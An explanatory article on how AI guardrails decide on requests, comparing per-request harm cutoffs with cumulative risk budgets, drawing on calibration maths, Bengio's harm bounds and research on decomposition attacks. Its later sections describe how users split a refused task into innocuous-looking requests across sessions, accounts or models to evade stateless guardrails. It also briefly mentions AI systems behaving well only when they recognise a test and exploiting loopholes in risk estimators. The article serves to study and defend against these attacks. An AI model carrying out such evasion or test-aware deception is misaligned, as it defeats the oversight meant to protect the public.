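# Judging AI requests one at a time or by their total risk: harm cutoffs, cumulative budgets and split-up tasks

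## How AI safeguards decide on a request

AI safeguards are measures companies take to keep their AI systems from helping people do harm. A company that offers a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude, trains the model to decline some requests and then adds checks around it. Each of these checks, called a *guardrail*, is a separate program that allows or blocks the model's answers or actions. Guardrails cover subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, where much of the dangerous knowledge also has legitimate uses.

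A *request* is one message from a user or one action that an AI agent proposes, such as running a command. A guardrail must decide on a request before the service releases the answer or carries out the action. A *session* is a series of requests that the service treats as one conversation or one agent task.

### The path of a request

Anthropic, which develops Claude, has published descriptions of its checks. A request to Claude passes through them in roughly the following order.

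The first step is the input check, in which a *classifier* (a program that sorts items into categories) rates how likely the user's message is to be harmful. The classifier is often a language model too, trained or instructed for this one job. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes several classifiers that run at once during a conversation, each checking for a specific kind of harm.

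If the message passes the input check, the model starts writing and the output check starts at the same time. In the notation of *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), an input check estimates $p(Y \mid X)$, the probability of a label $Y$ ("safe" or "unsafe") given the user's text $X$. An output check estimates $p(Y \mid X, R)$, which adds the model's response $R$. The output check needs $X$ because the same response can be safe or unsafe depending on the request. For example, "About four hours at room temperature" may answer a question about bread dough or about something dangerous.

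Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives this as a reason for abandoning separate input and output classifiers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the replacement, an "exchange classifier" that first reads the message alone, then reads the response a few tokens (word fragments) at a time, together with the conversation that led to it. Testers Anthropic had asked to break the system found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts after the change, compared with 13 in 695,000 before, which is about half the rate. The size of the improvement is uncertain because they found only two after the change.

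Chat services send out text as the model produces it, so a guardrail that checks the output has to keep pace with the model. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two options. The guardrail can hold the answer back, which delays the first word, or it can let the opening through, in which case a later block cannot remove text already sent.

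Then the service releases the answer or refuses. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* says that a refusal can come before any output or partway through the answer, and that it usually includes a category such as "cyber" or "bio". A developer can have the refused request sent to another Claude model (a less capable one for some categories), so the user may still get an answer. The guide also warns that benign cybersecurity work and beneficial life-science work can trigger the classifiers.

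The service can still review an answer after releasing it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses. Claude then writes a brief assessment of whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind, and with what priority a human should look at it. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Both figures measure agreement with that classifier, which also makes mistakes. An article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), reports that the system groups the flags by organisation every night and passes accounts with several serious flags in one day to the safety team.

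Staff can then warn, suspend or ban the user. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts for violations of any of its policies. In the same months it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about one for every ten appeals. Most banned users never appealed, so this ratio doesn't measure how often bans in general are wrong. A safeguards report by Anthropic lists more layers, including access controls, a bug bounty programme and threat intelligence, but the guardrail is the layer that has to decide on a request immediately.

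### From a score to a decision

A classifier produces a number, the *classifier score*. The simplest kind in the system that Cunningham and colleagues built is a linear probe, a small formula that reads the values a language model computes internally as it processes text. The probe multiplies each value by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant, and so obtains a number $z$, the logit, which can be anything from very negative to very positive. The sigmoid function then squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

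$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Guard models that are language models write "safe" or "unsafe", and engineers get a score by comparing the probabilities that the models give to the two words.

A score of 0.8 looks like an 80% chance of harm, but nothing in either procedure makes it one. A score is *calibrated* when the number matches the frequency: among all the requests that score about 0.8, about 80% really are harmful. The usual measure of the gap is the expected calibration error. It works on the classifier's confidence in whichever label it chose, so a guard that is 95% sure of "safe" counts as 95% confident. The range from 0 to 1 falls into $M$ equal bins, and for each bin one compares the average confidence with the share of labels that turned out right:

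$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of predictions. If a guard labels the 1,000 requests in a bin with an average confidence of 0.95 and gets 850 right, the gap between its confidence and accuracy in that bin is 0.10.

To turn a score into a decision, the operator picks a *cutoff* $\tau$, and the guardrail blocks every request with $s > \tau$. A *missed harm* occurs when the guardrail releases an answer that later contributes to harm, and a *false block* occurs when it refuses a request that would have led to no harm. Raising the cutoff reduces false blocks but increases missed harm.

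A plain cutoff works with uncalibrated scores as long as more dangerous requests score higher than less dangerous ones, because the operator can adjust $\tau$ until the results look acceptable. Cunningham and colleagues took this approach when they compared classifiers, setting each cutoff so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. This fixes how often ordinary users are refused, but the cutoff does not correspond to any particular probability of harm. Calibration becomes necessary when the rule is stated in terms of probability, as in "block when the chance of harm exceeds 1%", or when someone wants to add up the estimated risks of many requests.

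Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConformalGuard* that a cutoff tuned on a validation set, a sample held back for testing, does not guarantee the same false-alarm rate in use, so the refusal rate can change too. They also found that scores obtained by asking a language model took only 10 or 11 different values, which gives the operator only about that many places to set the cutoff. Their own method guarantees a limit on false alarms if new legitimate inputs resemble the old ones, but it does not guarantee a limit on missed harm. For one classifier, on email traffic in which 2% of messages belonged to the class it was looking for, the method removed 25 needless reviews per 10,000 emails (95% confidence interval 10 to 43).

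Operators can also chain classifiers. In the final system of Cunningham and colleagues, a lightweight probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a classifier that uses more compute. The system then combines the two logits as $0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$ and applies the cutoff to the result. The first stage can have a high false-alarm rate because it only escalates requests and never refuses them. Over a month of real traffic, the whole chain flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% refused by an earlier generation.

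### Why most alarms are false

Whether 0.05% is a lot depends on the share of requests that are harmful, called the *base rate*. When harms are rare, the base rate matters more than any other factor.

Suppose that 1 request in 100,000 is harmful (an invented but plausible figure), and that a detector catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Ten million requests would then divide as follows.

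| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 99,999 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,899,901 |
| All | 100 | 9,999,900 |

For every true alarm there are about 1,100 false ones. Bayes' rule gives the same result as a probability:

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.00001}{0.9 \times 0.00001 + 0.01 \times 0.99999} \approx 0.0009$$

On a test set where half of the requests are harmful, the same detector would be right in 99 of 100 alarms. The difference comes only from the share of requests that are harmful.

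Catching more of the harmful requests barely reduces the number of false alarms for each true one. A detector that missed nothing would still raise 1,000. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.05% reduces the number far more, to about 56, even with the catch rate still at 90%.

The same effect applies to calibration. If engineers calibrate a classifier on a test set in which half the requests are harmful, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in favour of harm on that set. In traffic where 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, the same evidence leaves about a 1 in 11,000 chance of harm. A score is calibrated for a particular population, and engineers seldom have labels for live traffic.

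The effect of a false alarm depends on the stage at which it occurs. If the detector in the table blocked every request it flagged, about 100,000 harmless requests in ten million would be refused. If it only sorted conversations for later review, no user would lose an answer, and reviewers could start with the highest-priority conversations. A false-alarm rate of 1% can therefore be tolerable for the self-assessment that Zhang and colleagues describe but far too high for a guardrail on the same traffic.

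### History and the unit of account

An account's earlier requests can change the odds that it is harmful. Suppose that 1 account in 100,000 exists to do harm, that 90% of its requests set off the alarm, and that 1% of everyone else's do. After one alarm, the odds that the account is harmful are about 1 to 1,100. A second alarm raises them to about 1 to 12 if it is independent of the first. In practice alarms are not independent, since a toxicologist whose work sets off the classifier on Monday will probably set it off all week. Still, the second alarm is evidence that the service would miss if it checked each request on its own.

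A *stateless* safeguard uses only the current request, while a *stateful* one also uses earlier requests. Sun and colleagues write that most language model services rely on stateless defences. The two categories overlap a little, because a chat service normally gives the model the whole conversation so far with each new message, and an exchange classifier that reads this text is using earlier requests from the same session. The classifier no longer has those requests once the user opens a new session.

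A safeguard that reads an entire session may still decide only whether the next answer is harmful in that context, or it may keep a running total of risk. To keep a total, someone must choose the *unit of account*, the set of requests whose risk is added together. The unit may be a session, an account (the registered identity under which requests arrive) or all the traffic of the service.

For example, a service might refuse any direct request for a harmful task that can be completed with four pieces, A, B, C and D, but not with fewer. Ordinary users also want each piece for their own purposes, so a request for A looks normal when a guardrail checks it by itself. Splitting the task in this way is *decomposition*, and combining the four answers where the service can't monitor it is *pooling*. A *matched benign request* is an ordinary user's request for A, which asks for the same thing as the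 harmful one but leads to no harm.

Suppose one person splits a task into four requests, asking for A and B in one session, C the next day from the same account, and D from a second account. A safeguard that adds up requests by session never counts more than two pieces together, and one that adds them up by account counts at most three. Only a total over all traffic includes all four, but it also includes every matching benign request from other users. Sun and colleagues describe how histories that are too narrow let the task through, while histories that merge unrelated users make harmless people look dangerous.

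### Each request or the total

Several groups have concluded that checking single requests is not enough. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, observe that the individual queries in a split-up task do not appear harmful, and call stateful defences a promising countermeasure. Anthropic, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, takes the same view of the most sophisticated misuse, which can spread over many sessions and accounts. With its model Fable 5, the company began keeping customers' data for 30 days so that it could correlate requests over time. For business customers who want no data retained, it has built a system that looks for misuse across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports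 that this system entered public beta in November 2026.

People who agree that history is useful can still disagree about whether a safeguard should limit the risk of each request or the total risk. Under a *per-request harm cutoff*, the guardrail blocks a request when its estimated probability of harm exceeds a fixed threshold. This rule needs no stored history and never refuses one user because of what another has asked. However, it does not limit how many small risks the service accepts, and in the example it may well allow A, B, C and D one after another. Under a *cumulative risk budget*, the service caps total estimated risk and deducts the estimated risk of each answer it releases. This limits the total if the estimates are sound and the service knows whose requests to count together. The drawback is that the service may refuse a harmless request because earlier answers have used up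 the budget.

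## The per-request harm cutoff

A per-request harm cutoff compares an estimated probability with a fixed limit. Let $x$ be the request, let $c$ be whatever context the guardrail can use, and let $H = 1$ mean that releasing the answer leads to harm. The guardrail blocks the request when

$$\hat{P}(H = 1 \mid x, c) > C$$

and otherwise allows it. The hat marks an estimate, since nobody knows the true probability.

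$C$ is a probability of harm, unlike the cutoff $\tau$ on a raw classifier score. An operator who sets $C = 0.001$ accepts at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm from any one answer. The rule enforces that limit only if the estimates of harm are calibrated or too high.

### Choosing C

A comparison of expected harm and expected benefit gives the value of $C$. Suppose that a harmless answer is worth $B$, that a harmful one costs $L$ in the same units, and that a refusal gains and loses nothing. Releasing an answer with harm probability $p$ then has an expected value of $(1-p)B - pL$, which is positive when

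$$p < \frac{B}{B+L} = C$$

If the harm is 999 times the benefit, $C$ is 1 in 1,000. A request with $p = 0.0005$ has an expected value of $0.5B$, so the guardrail should allow it. At $p = 0.002$ the expected value is $-B$, so the guardrail should refuse.

No single $C$ suits every subject. When the possible harm is a million times the benefit, the limit is about 1 in a million, and when the harm is smaller than the benefit, the limit is above one half. An operator who applies one cutoff to all requests will be too strict about minor harms, too lax about catastrophic ones, or both.

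The same quantities appear in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh how likely, severe and reversible a harm would be, and how many people it would affect, against the educational, creative, economic or emotional value of the answer. It also tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe. In the formula, an operator who sees no value in answering sets $B = 0$, which makes $C = 0$ and blocks every request that carries any risk.

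Refusing a request does not always prevent the harm, because the user may find the same information elsewhere. If harm follows a refusal with probability $p_0$, then answering adds only $p - p_0$ to the probability of harm, and for small probabilities the guardrail should allow the request when $(p - p_0)L < B$. The benefit is smaller too, since honest users can also look elsewhere. The guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) uses a similar difference, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$), and a separate limit for the whole deployment.

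The derivation also assumes that each answer has its own $B$ and $L$, and this assumption matters more for split-up tasks. If causing harm requires four answers together, the harm from releasing one depends on whether the same person gets the other three.

### A bound when the true probability is unknown

Several explanations of the world may fit the available data equally well and still disagree about whether an action is dangerous. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) looks for a number the guardrail can calculate that is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

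They illustrate the idea with a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. Averaging the members' forecasts fails if the correct member is in the minority. A guardrail that uses the highest forecast can't underestimate the risk, but one member with a far-fetched theory could veto everything. The solution is to use the highest forecast among the members whose theories are plausible.

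In the mathematical version, each theory $i$ starts with a prior probability $P(i)$ and assigns a probability $P_i(Z_{1:t})$ to the observations made up to time $t$. Bayes' rule gives its posterior, the probability of the theory after those observations:

$$P(i \mid Z_{1:t}) = \frac{P(i)\,P_i(Z_{1:t})}{\sum_j P(j)\,P_j(Z_{1:t})}$$

Next, rank the theories from most to least probable and write $i_n$ for the one in place $n$. A theory counts as plausible if it holds at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories above it:

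$$I^{\alpha}_t = \Bigl\{\, i_n : P(i_n \mid Z_{1:t}) \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} P(i_m \mid Z_{1:t}) \Bigr\}$$

Proposition 4.5 of the paper then bounds the harm probability under the true theory $i^*$. If $\alpha < \delta P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the following holds at every time $t$ and for every context $x_t$ (here the situation together with the action under consideration):

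$$P(H_t = 1 \mid Z_{1:t}, i^*, x_t) \le \max_{i \in I^{\alpha}_t} P(H_t = 1 \mid Z_{1:t}, i, x_t)$$

The guardrail compares the right-hand side with $C$. An invented example with four theories shows how much depends on $\alpha$.

| Theory | Posterior | Forecast probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The posterior-weighted average is about 0.037. With $\alpha = 0.05$, theories 1 to 3 count as plausible and the guardrail uses 0.30. With $\alpha = 0.1$, theory 3 no longer counts as plausible and the guardrail uses 0.01, which is less than the average. Under a cutoff of $C = 0.1$, the guardrail would block the action with $\alpha = 0.05$ and allow it with $\alpha = 0.1$.

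The proof relies on the fact that evidence rarely counts heavily against the truth. If theory $i^*$ generates the data, $1/P(i^* \mid Z_{1:t})$ does not increase over time in expectation. Ville's inequality, a standard result about such processes, then implies that the chance of its ever reaching $1/(\delta P(i^*))$ is at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior of the true theory never falls below $\delta P(i^*)$, which is more than $\alpha$. The true theory therefore stays in the plausible set, so the highest forecast in that set is at least as high as the true theory's.

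The observations need not be independent or come from a fixed distribution. This matters for an agent because its choices change the data it sees. Bengio and colleagues also prove a version for independent data, which uses the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. It holds after some finite number of observations, which the theorem does not specify.

The other assumptions are harder to meet. The true theory must be on the list with a nonzero prior. The paper illustrates what can otherwise go wrong with a fair coin and two theories, one that the coin favors heads and one that it favors tails. As the tosses accumulate, the posterior keeps swinging between near-certainty in one wrong theory and near-certainty in the other.

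The bound can also require a very small $\alpha$. If the true theory has a prior of 1 in 1,000 and the operator accepts a 5% chance that the bound fails, $\alpha$ must be below 0.00005. A longer list of theories is more likely to include the true one, but it usually leaves each theory with a smaller prior. The operator then has to lower $\alpha$ and admit more far-fetched theories, which makes the guardrail more cautious.

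Someone must also define harm as a yes-or-no event and supply data about it, which the paper leaves to future work. A real system would have to approximate the posteriors with a neural network, and the theorem does not cover the network's mistakes. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with the possibility that an agent learns to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

### The exploding bandit

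Bengio and colleagues tested such guardrails on a problem small enough for exact calculation. In a *bandit* problem, named after slot machines, an agent repeatedly picks one of several arms and receives a reward. This one had 10 arms, each with 10 features that were either present or absent. A hidden list determined which features counted toward the reward, and an arm's average reward was the number of those features it had. The agent began by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely and updated its beliefs after each reward.

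If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended, which the authors call a death. They set the threshold near the average reward expected from the best arm, so the arms with the highest rewards were also the most dangerous. They wanted to imitate situations in which profit conflicts with safety. An episode also ended after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejected every arm.

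The authors ran 10,000 episodes with several values of $C$ and compared four guardrails.

| Estimate that the guardrail compared with $C$ | Result |
|---|---|
| True harm probability, which a real guardrail would not know | Almost no deaths at small $C$, many at $C = 0.1$ |
| Posterior-weighted average over all theories | No deaths at small $C$, frequent deaths at larger $C$, and generally less reward than with the true probability |
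| Highest forecast in the plausible set | Anything from very cautious to reckless, depending on $\alpha$ |
| Forecast from the version for independent data | Very cautious, although its assumptions did not hold |

With $\alpha$ close to 1, the guardrail that used the plausible set rarely rejected an arm, and the agent often died. The agent got more reward this way, but at $C = 0.1$ it died so early that its reward began to fall. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so both deaths and rewards were low, even at larger values of $C$. At intermediate values of $\alpha$, the guardrail did sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse than the simple average.

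So the experiment gives little reason to prefer the pessimistic estimate at the settings where the agent can still get much done. The theorem doesn't help at those settings either, because with 1,024 equally likely lists it guarantees a safe estimate with a frequency of at least $1 - 1024\alpha$, which is above zero only when $\alpha$ is below about 0.001.

In a separate test, the agent picked arms at random, with no rejections or deaths. For larger $\alpha$, the estimates were at or above the true harm probability far more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, the estimates were usually too low when $\alpha$ was large. The overall success rate was high because of the less dangerous arms, where an underestimate would have mattered less.

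The guardrail with the true probabilities is the most informative for the choice between a cutoff and a budget, because it made no estimation errors. At $C = 0.1$ it still allowed many deaths. Bengio and colleagues explain why in a footnote: if every action in an episode had a harm probability of 0.1, the chance of dying at some point in 25 steps would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{25} \approx 0.93$$

Each of those actions would comply with the cutoff. The theorem has the same limitation because $C$ limits only the risk of a single step, even though all the bounds hold together over the whole run with probability at least $1-\delta$.

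### Scientist AI as a guardrail

Harm probabilities can't be calculated exactly outside toy problems, so a practical guardrail must estimate them for real requests. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that could do this, called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict events without pursuing goals. Its *world model* would generate theories to explain the data, and its *inference machine* would use these theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question.

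To check another AI's proposed action, Scientist AI would first generate the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, since a rule such as "do not endanger the public" can mean several things. It would then estimate the probability that the action violates at least one interpretation, and the guardrail would reject the action if that probability exceeded a threshold. The 2024 bound relies on pessimistic assumptions about how the world works, and this procedure also makes pessimistic assumptions about what the rule means.

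The guardrail would also reject requests whose premises are contradictory or extremely improbable. A conditional probability is undefined when its condition has probability zero, so any number would then be as correct as any other.

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues for checking every action while the AI is running, as well as testing it thoroughly before release, because tests are spot checks. Attackers may try things that the testers did not think of, and an AI that recognises a test has a temporary reason to behave well.

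The 2025 paper sets out a short-term and a long-term research plan. The short-term plan is to fine-tune an existing language model to generate explanations and estimate risks. The long-term plan is to train a new system from scratch, so that it doesn't pick up human-like goals by imitating human text. The paper also requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks, so that the AI can't easily get around it.

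Scientist AI would be stateless. Each query would go to a fresh instance, and two identical queries would get the same result. The design avoids memory that persists between queries because it could help hidden goals develop. As a result, the guardrail would have information about earlier requests only if someone included them in the query.

*AI Safety* (2026) describes a later architecture that combines the predictor with independent verification and operational controls. The predictor estimates benefits, harms and uncertainty before an agent takes a consequential step, such as deploying a software patch. The other controls cover the rest of the system.

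How the agent receives the estimate can also matter. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an agent that was handling an appeal to restore a video and planned to file a dispute. A predictor gave the plan a risk score of 0.0, and the agent concluded that all the procedural conditions were satisfied and went ahead. This single case shows a risk of giving the agent the score as advice, since a low score may encourage it to proceed. A guardrail that only blocks actions above $C$ gives no such encouragement.

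### Three meanings of harm probability

$H$ can stand for any yes-or-no event, so the mathematics does not determine what "the probability of harm" means. People use the phrase in at least three ways, and the same request can pass under one and fail under another.

*Harm from the answer alone* is the chance that someone would do harm with the answer if they got nothing else from the service. A guardrail estimates this chance if its designers trained it to judge whether a text is dangerous on its own.

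*Harm given the visible history* also considers earlier requests that the service can connect with this one. If $h$ is that history, the guardrail estimates $P(H = 1 \mid x, h)$. The self-assessments that Zhang and colleagues collect from Claude are close to this because Claude assesses the entire conversation, though only after responding. A guardrail that uses $h$ still applies a per-request cutoff if it compares only the new request's probability with $C$ and keeps no running total.

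*Harm across senders* is an average over everyone who might plausibly send the same message. If $u$ stands for a sender, the average is

$$P(H = 1 \mid x) = \sum_u P(u \mid x)\,P(H = 1 \mid x, u)$$

The constitution recommends that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them, so that each response works more like a policy than an individual choice. Its example is the question of which common household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when combined. Most people who ask are probably curious or want to stay safe, the information is easy to find, and the few who mean harm gain little from the answer, so Claude can probably say what not to mix. Claude should be more hesitant to give detailed instructions for making such gases.

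The constitution sets no fixed cutoff for this test. It says some tasks might be so risky that Claude should refuse them even if only one user in a thousand, or one in a million, "could use them to cause harm to others". Other tasks would be fine even if most of the people asking had bad intentions, because the possible harm is low or the benefit to everyone else is high. Both statements agree with the formula for $C$, which supports refusing at 1 in a million if the harm is about a million times the benefit, and helping a mostly malicious group if the harm is smaller than the benefit.

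However, the wording is "could". The probability of harm is the share of users who could do harm, multiplied by the chance that such a user would try and the chance that the attempt would succeed, so it is smaller than that share. A rule that refuses whenever 1 user in 1,000 *could* do harm is therefore stricter than a cutoff of $C = 0.001$.

### Advantages of a cutoff

Speed is the most obvious advantage. The guardrail makes one estimate per request and does not have to search for related requests while the user waits. Using the history of the current session takes little extra computation. In the system that Zhang and colleagues describe, the model has already processed the conversation and kept the intermediate results, so it can assess the conversation without rereading it all. Delay becomes a problem mainly when the guardrail must find and compare requests from other sessions or accounts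 before deciding.

A cutoff is also better for privacy, because the service can delete each request as soon as it has decided whether to answer. Anthropic lists "individual privacy and freedom from undue surveillance" among the values that Claude should weigh. Keeping customers' data for 30 days to connect requests, as the company does with Fable 5, reduces their privacy even if nobody misuses the data.

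Equal treatment is another value on that list. If the guardrail uses only the message, two people who send the same message get the same decision, whatever they asked before. This protects a toxicologist whose ordinary work keeps setting off the classifier, but it also gives someone with a long record of alarming requests the same answer as everyone else. A guardrail that uses the visible history gives up some of this equality for better estimates.

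Finally, a stateless cutoff is easy to audit. An auditor who has the request, the value of $C$ and the guardrail version that made the decision can rerun the check, provided the guardrail always gives the same score to the same input. The auditor can also change one detail of a request, such as the language or the stated profession, and see whether the decision changes. To check a refusal under a cumulative budget, the auditor would also need the record of earlier releases that used up the budget, which may include other people's conversations.

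### What decomposition does to each estimate

A cutoff on the harm from each answer alone fails when someone splits a harmful task across several requests. Nobody can complete the task that requires all four pieces, A, B, C and D, with only one of them, so the probability of this harm from any one piece alone is zero. A better classifier would not help, because zero is the correct estimate for each piece.

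The average over senders includes the people who are collecting all four pieces. Suppose 1 in 100,000 people who ask for A is one of them, and half of those succeed. The harm probability for A is then 0.000005, and a cutoff of 0.001 allows it. A cutoff low enough to block it would also refuse the other 99,999 people, whose benign requests look the same. By the formula for $C$, that is worth doing only if the harm is at least about 200,000 times as large as the benefit of an answer, which might be true for a catastrophic weapon. Anthropic suggests that thinking in terms of policies can help when users split a harmful task into innocuous-seeming parts. This requires Claude or the guardrail to recognise which task a part belongs to, and every honest user who wants that part is then refused too.

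A cutoff that uses the visible history can separate the two groups if that history contains the other pieces. If 1 in 10 people who have already obtained A, B and C is attempting the task, and half of those succeed, the harm probability when one of these people asks for D is 0.05. That is 50 times the cutoff, so the guardrail blocks the request. But if the person asks for D from a second account, the request appears to come from a new user with no history. If people request D as often as A, and equally few of them are attempting the task, the estimate is back at 0.000005 and the guardrail releases the last piece.

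## Tasks split into innocuous requests

Sun and colleagues make the definition of decomposition exact with three conditions:

1. The service refuses a direct request for the whole task.
2. The requester, who may have an AI model of their own, cannot complete the task without the service.
3. The requester can split the task into two or more requests, each of which the service should allow if it sees that request alone. The answers complete the task together, but no single answer does.

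For example, a newspaper might run a prize crossword and offer a chatbot that helps readers with clues. To win, a reader must send in a phrase that combines the answers to four marked clues. The chatbot refuses to reveal the phrase, but it explains any single clue, because most people who ask about one only want to finish the grid. A reader who can't solve the four clues can ask about each one separately and then put the phrase together.

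Let $I$ be the set of pieces the task requires and $G$ the set of answers the requester has obtained. The task is complete when $I \subseteq G$, so a service that reliably withheld any one member of $I$ would stop it.

The word "should" in the third condition means that a harmful request a guardrail lets through by mistake does not count as a piece, because a better guardrail would have refused it. The second condition excludes tasks for which the requester never needed the service.

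Sun and colleagues checked the conditions on 491 synthetic programming tasks. Two commercial models refused every task when it was presented whole. A smaller model, whose refusal training had been removed, then planned one request for each part of a task, and the researchers sent these requests to the service. For 262 tasks, the answers passed their tests and worked together. The researchers tried each request only once, so someone who retried might succeed more often.

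### Mosaic prompts and combinations of models

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, called such requests *mosaic prompts*. They started from the principle of compositionality, which holds that the meaning of a complex expression depends on its parts and on how they fit together. A forbidden text $w$ can then be written as

$$w = S(\{e_1, e_2, \dots, e_n\})$$

where each $e_i$ is a permissible text and $S$ is the structure that joins them. If the user asks for each $e_i$ in a separate conversation, a guardrail that checks one text at a time has neither the other parts nor $S$. It can make sure that every text it releases is permissible, but it can't make sure that the combination is.

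The idea of splitting a harmful task into innocuous parts is older than language models. Glukhov and colleagues point out that Isaac Asimov described a similar loophole in his Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. In his story, several robots each do something that seems innocent to them, and together they poison someone. The 2023 paper gives examples of mosaic prompts but does not measure how often they work.

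Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, measured success in a slightly different setting, where the adversary can choose among several models. At each step it picks a model and a prompt based on all earlier answers, and it wins if, within $N$ rounds, it gets an output that passes a fixed test.

In this setting, a frontier model (one of the most capable available) is safe because it refuses harmful requests, while a weak model may accept them but is safe because it can't carry them out. But many harmful tasks have a difficult, innocent part and an easy, harmful part, so the adversary can give the difficult part to the frontier model and the easy part to the weak one.

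One experiment aimed to produce working programs with a deliberate security flaw. The researchers used 100 programming questions with three possible flaws each, and GPT-4 judged whether each program both worked and had the flaw. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest frontier model they tried, never succeeded alone. The weak models had the following success rates.

| Weak model | Alone, one prompt | Alone, task split into steps | Combined with Claude 3 Opus |
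|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Splitting the task into steps for one model helped little or made things worse, so the gain came from the stronger model's answer. The gain varied widely. Llama 2 70B's success rate rose from about 3% to 43%, but Mixtral, which already succeeded a quarter of the time, gained only six percentage points. Mixtral and Mistral were hardly safe on this task even without the stronger model's help.

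In this experiment the frontier model received only one innocent request, fewer than the two that Sun and colleagues require. This kind of misuse is harder to stop with a cumulative budget than ordinary decomposition is, because the company running the frontier model has only one harmless-looking request to count, even if it knows who sent it. Everything else happens on a model the company doesn't control.

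### Four things that are not decomposition

Four other patterns produce harmful results from a service that refuses direct requests, or add up to harm over many requests. The crossword shows how they differ.

In a conversation that drifts, the reader starts with small talk about crosswords and moves closer to the prize phrase with every message, until the chatbot reveals the whole phrase in its last answer. A guardrail that checks this answer can block it without using the earlier messages, although they may help it detect where the conversation is going.

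With repeated tries, the reader asks for the phrase fifty times in different words and hopes that one request gets through. The guardrail should refuse every one of these requests, so any success is an error, and a better classifier makes fewer of these errors. Someone who splits a task may also retry any piece that the service refuses.

An encoded answer contains the complete phrase in a form that the reader can decode but the guardrail can't. Here too a single answer is enough, and the difficulty is recognising what it contains.

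The last pattern involves many unrelated users. Suppose a thousand readers each ask about one clue, and each then has a small chance of guessing the phrase. The chance that at least one of them guesses it may be large, even though nobody has combined any answers. Each request carries its own small risk, and refusing one reader doesn't stop the others. In a decomposed task, however, the pieces depend on one another, so a requester who never gets D gains nothing from A, B and C.

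Sun and colleagues make the same distinction when they compare decomposition with jailbreaks, attempts to make a model produce forbidden content directly. In decomposition, no individual answer has to be forbidden.

### Why a better classifier of single requests does not help

Suppose that a guardrail wants to know whether a request $x$ comes from someone who is splitting a harmful task (a "splitter") or from an ordinary user. By Bayes' rule, the odds are

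$$\frac{P(\text{splitter} \mid x)}{P(\text{ordinary} \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{splitter})}{P(x \mid \text{ordinary})} \times \frac{P(\text{splitter})}{P(\text{ordinary})}$$

The classifier can only contribute the first factor on the right, which compares how often the two groups send this text. If they send it equally often, the factor is 1 and the odds stay at the base rate, however capable the classifier is.

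If the groups word their requests differently, the factor can be larger. Suppose again that 1 in 100,000 people who ask for a piece are splitters, and that a certain wording is ten times as common among them. A request with this wording then has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming from a splitter, which is still far too low to justify a refusal in most subjects. Splitters can also copy the wording of ordinary users.

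When the texts are the same, the guardrail must refuse both groups at the same rate. Such refusals do stop some tasks, because a splitter needs every piece. If the guardrail refuses a random 10% of requests for each of four pieces, and nobody asks twice, it stops

$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34\%$$

of the split tasks. But it also refuses 10% of the matched benign requests, and a splitter who may ask again will soon get the missing piece.

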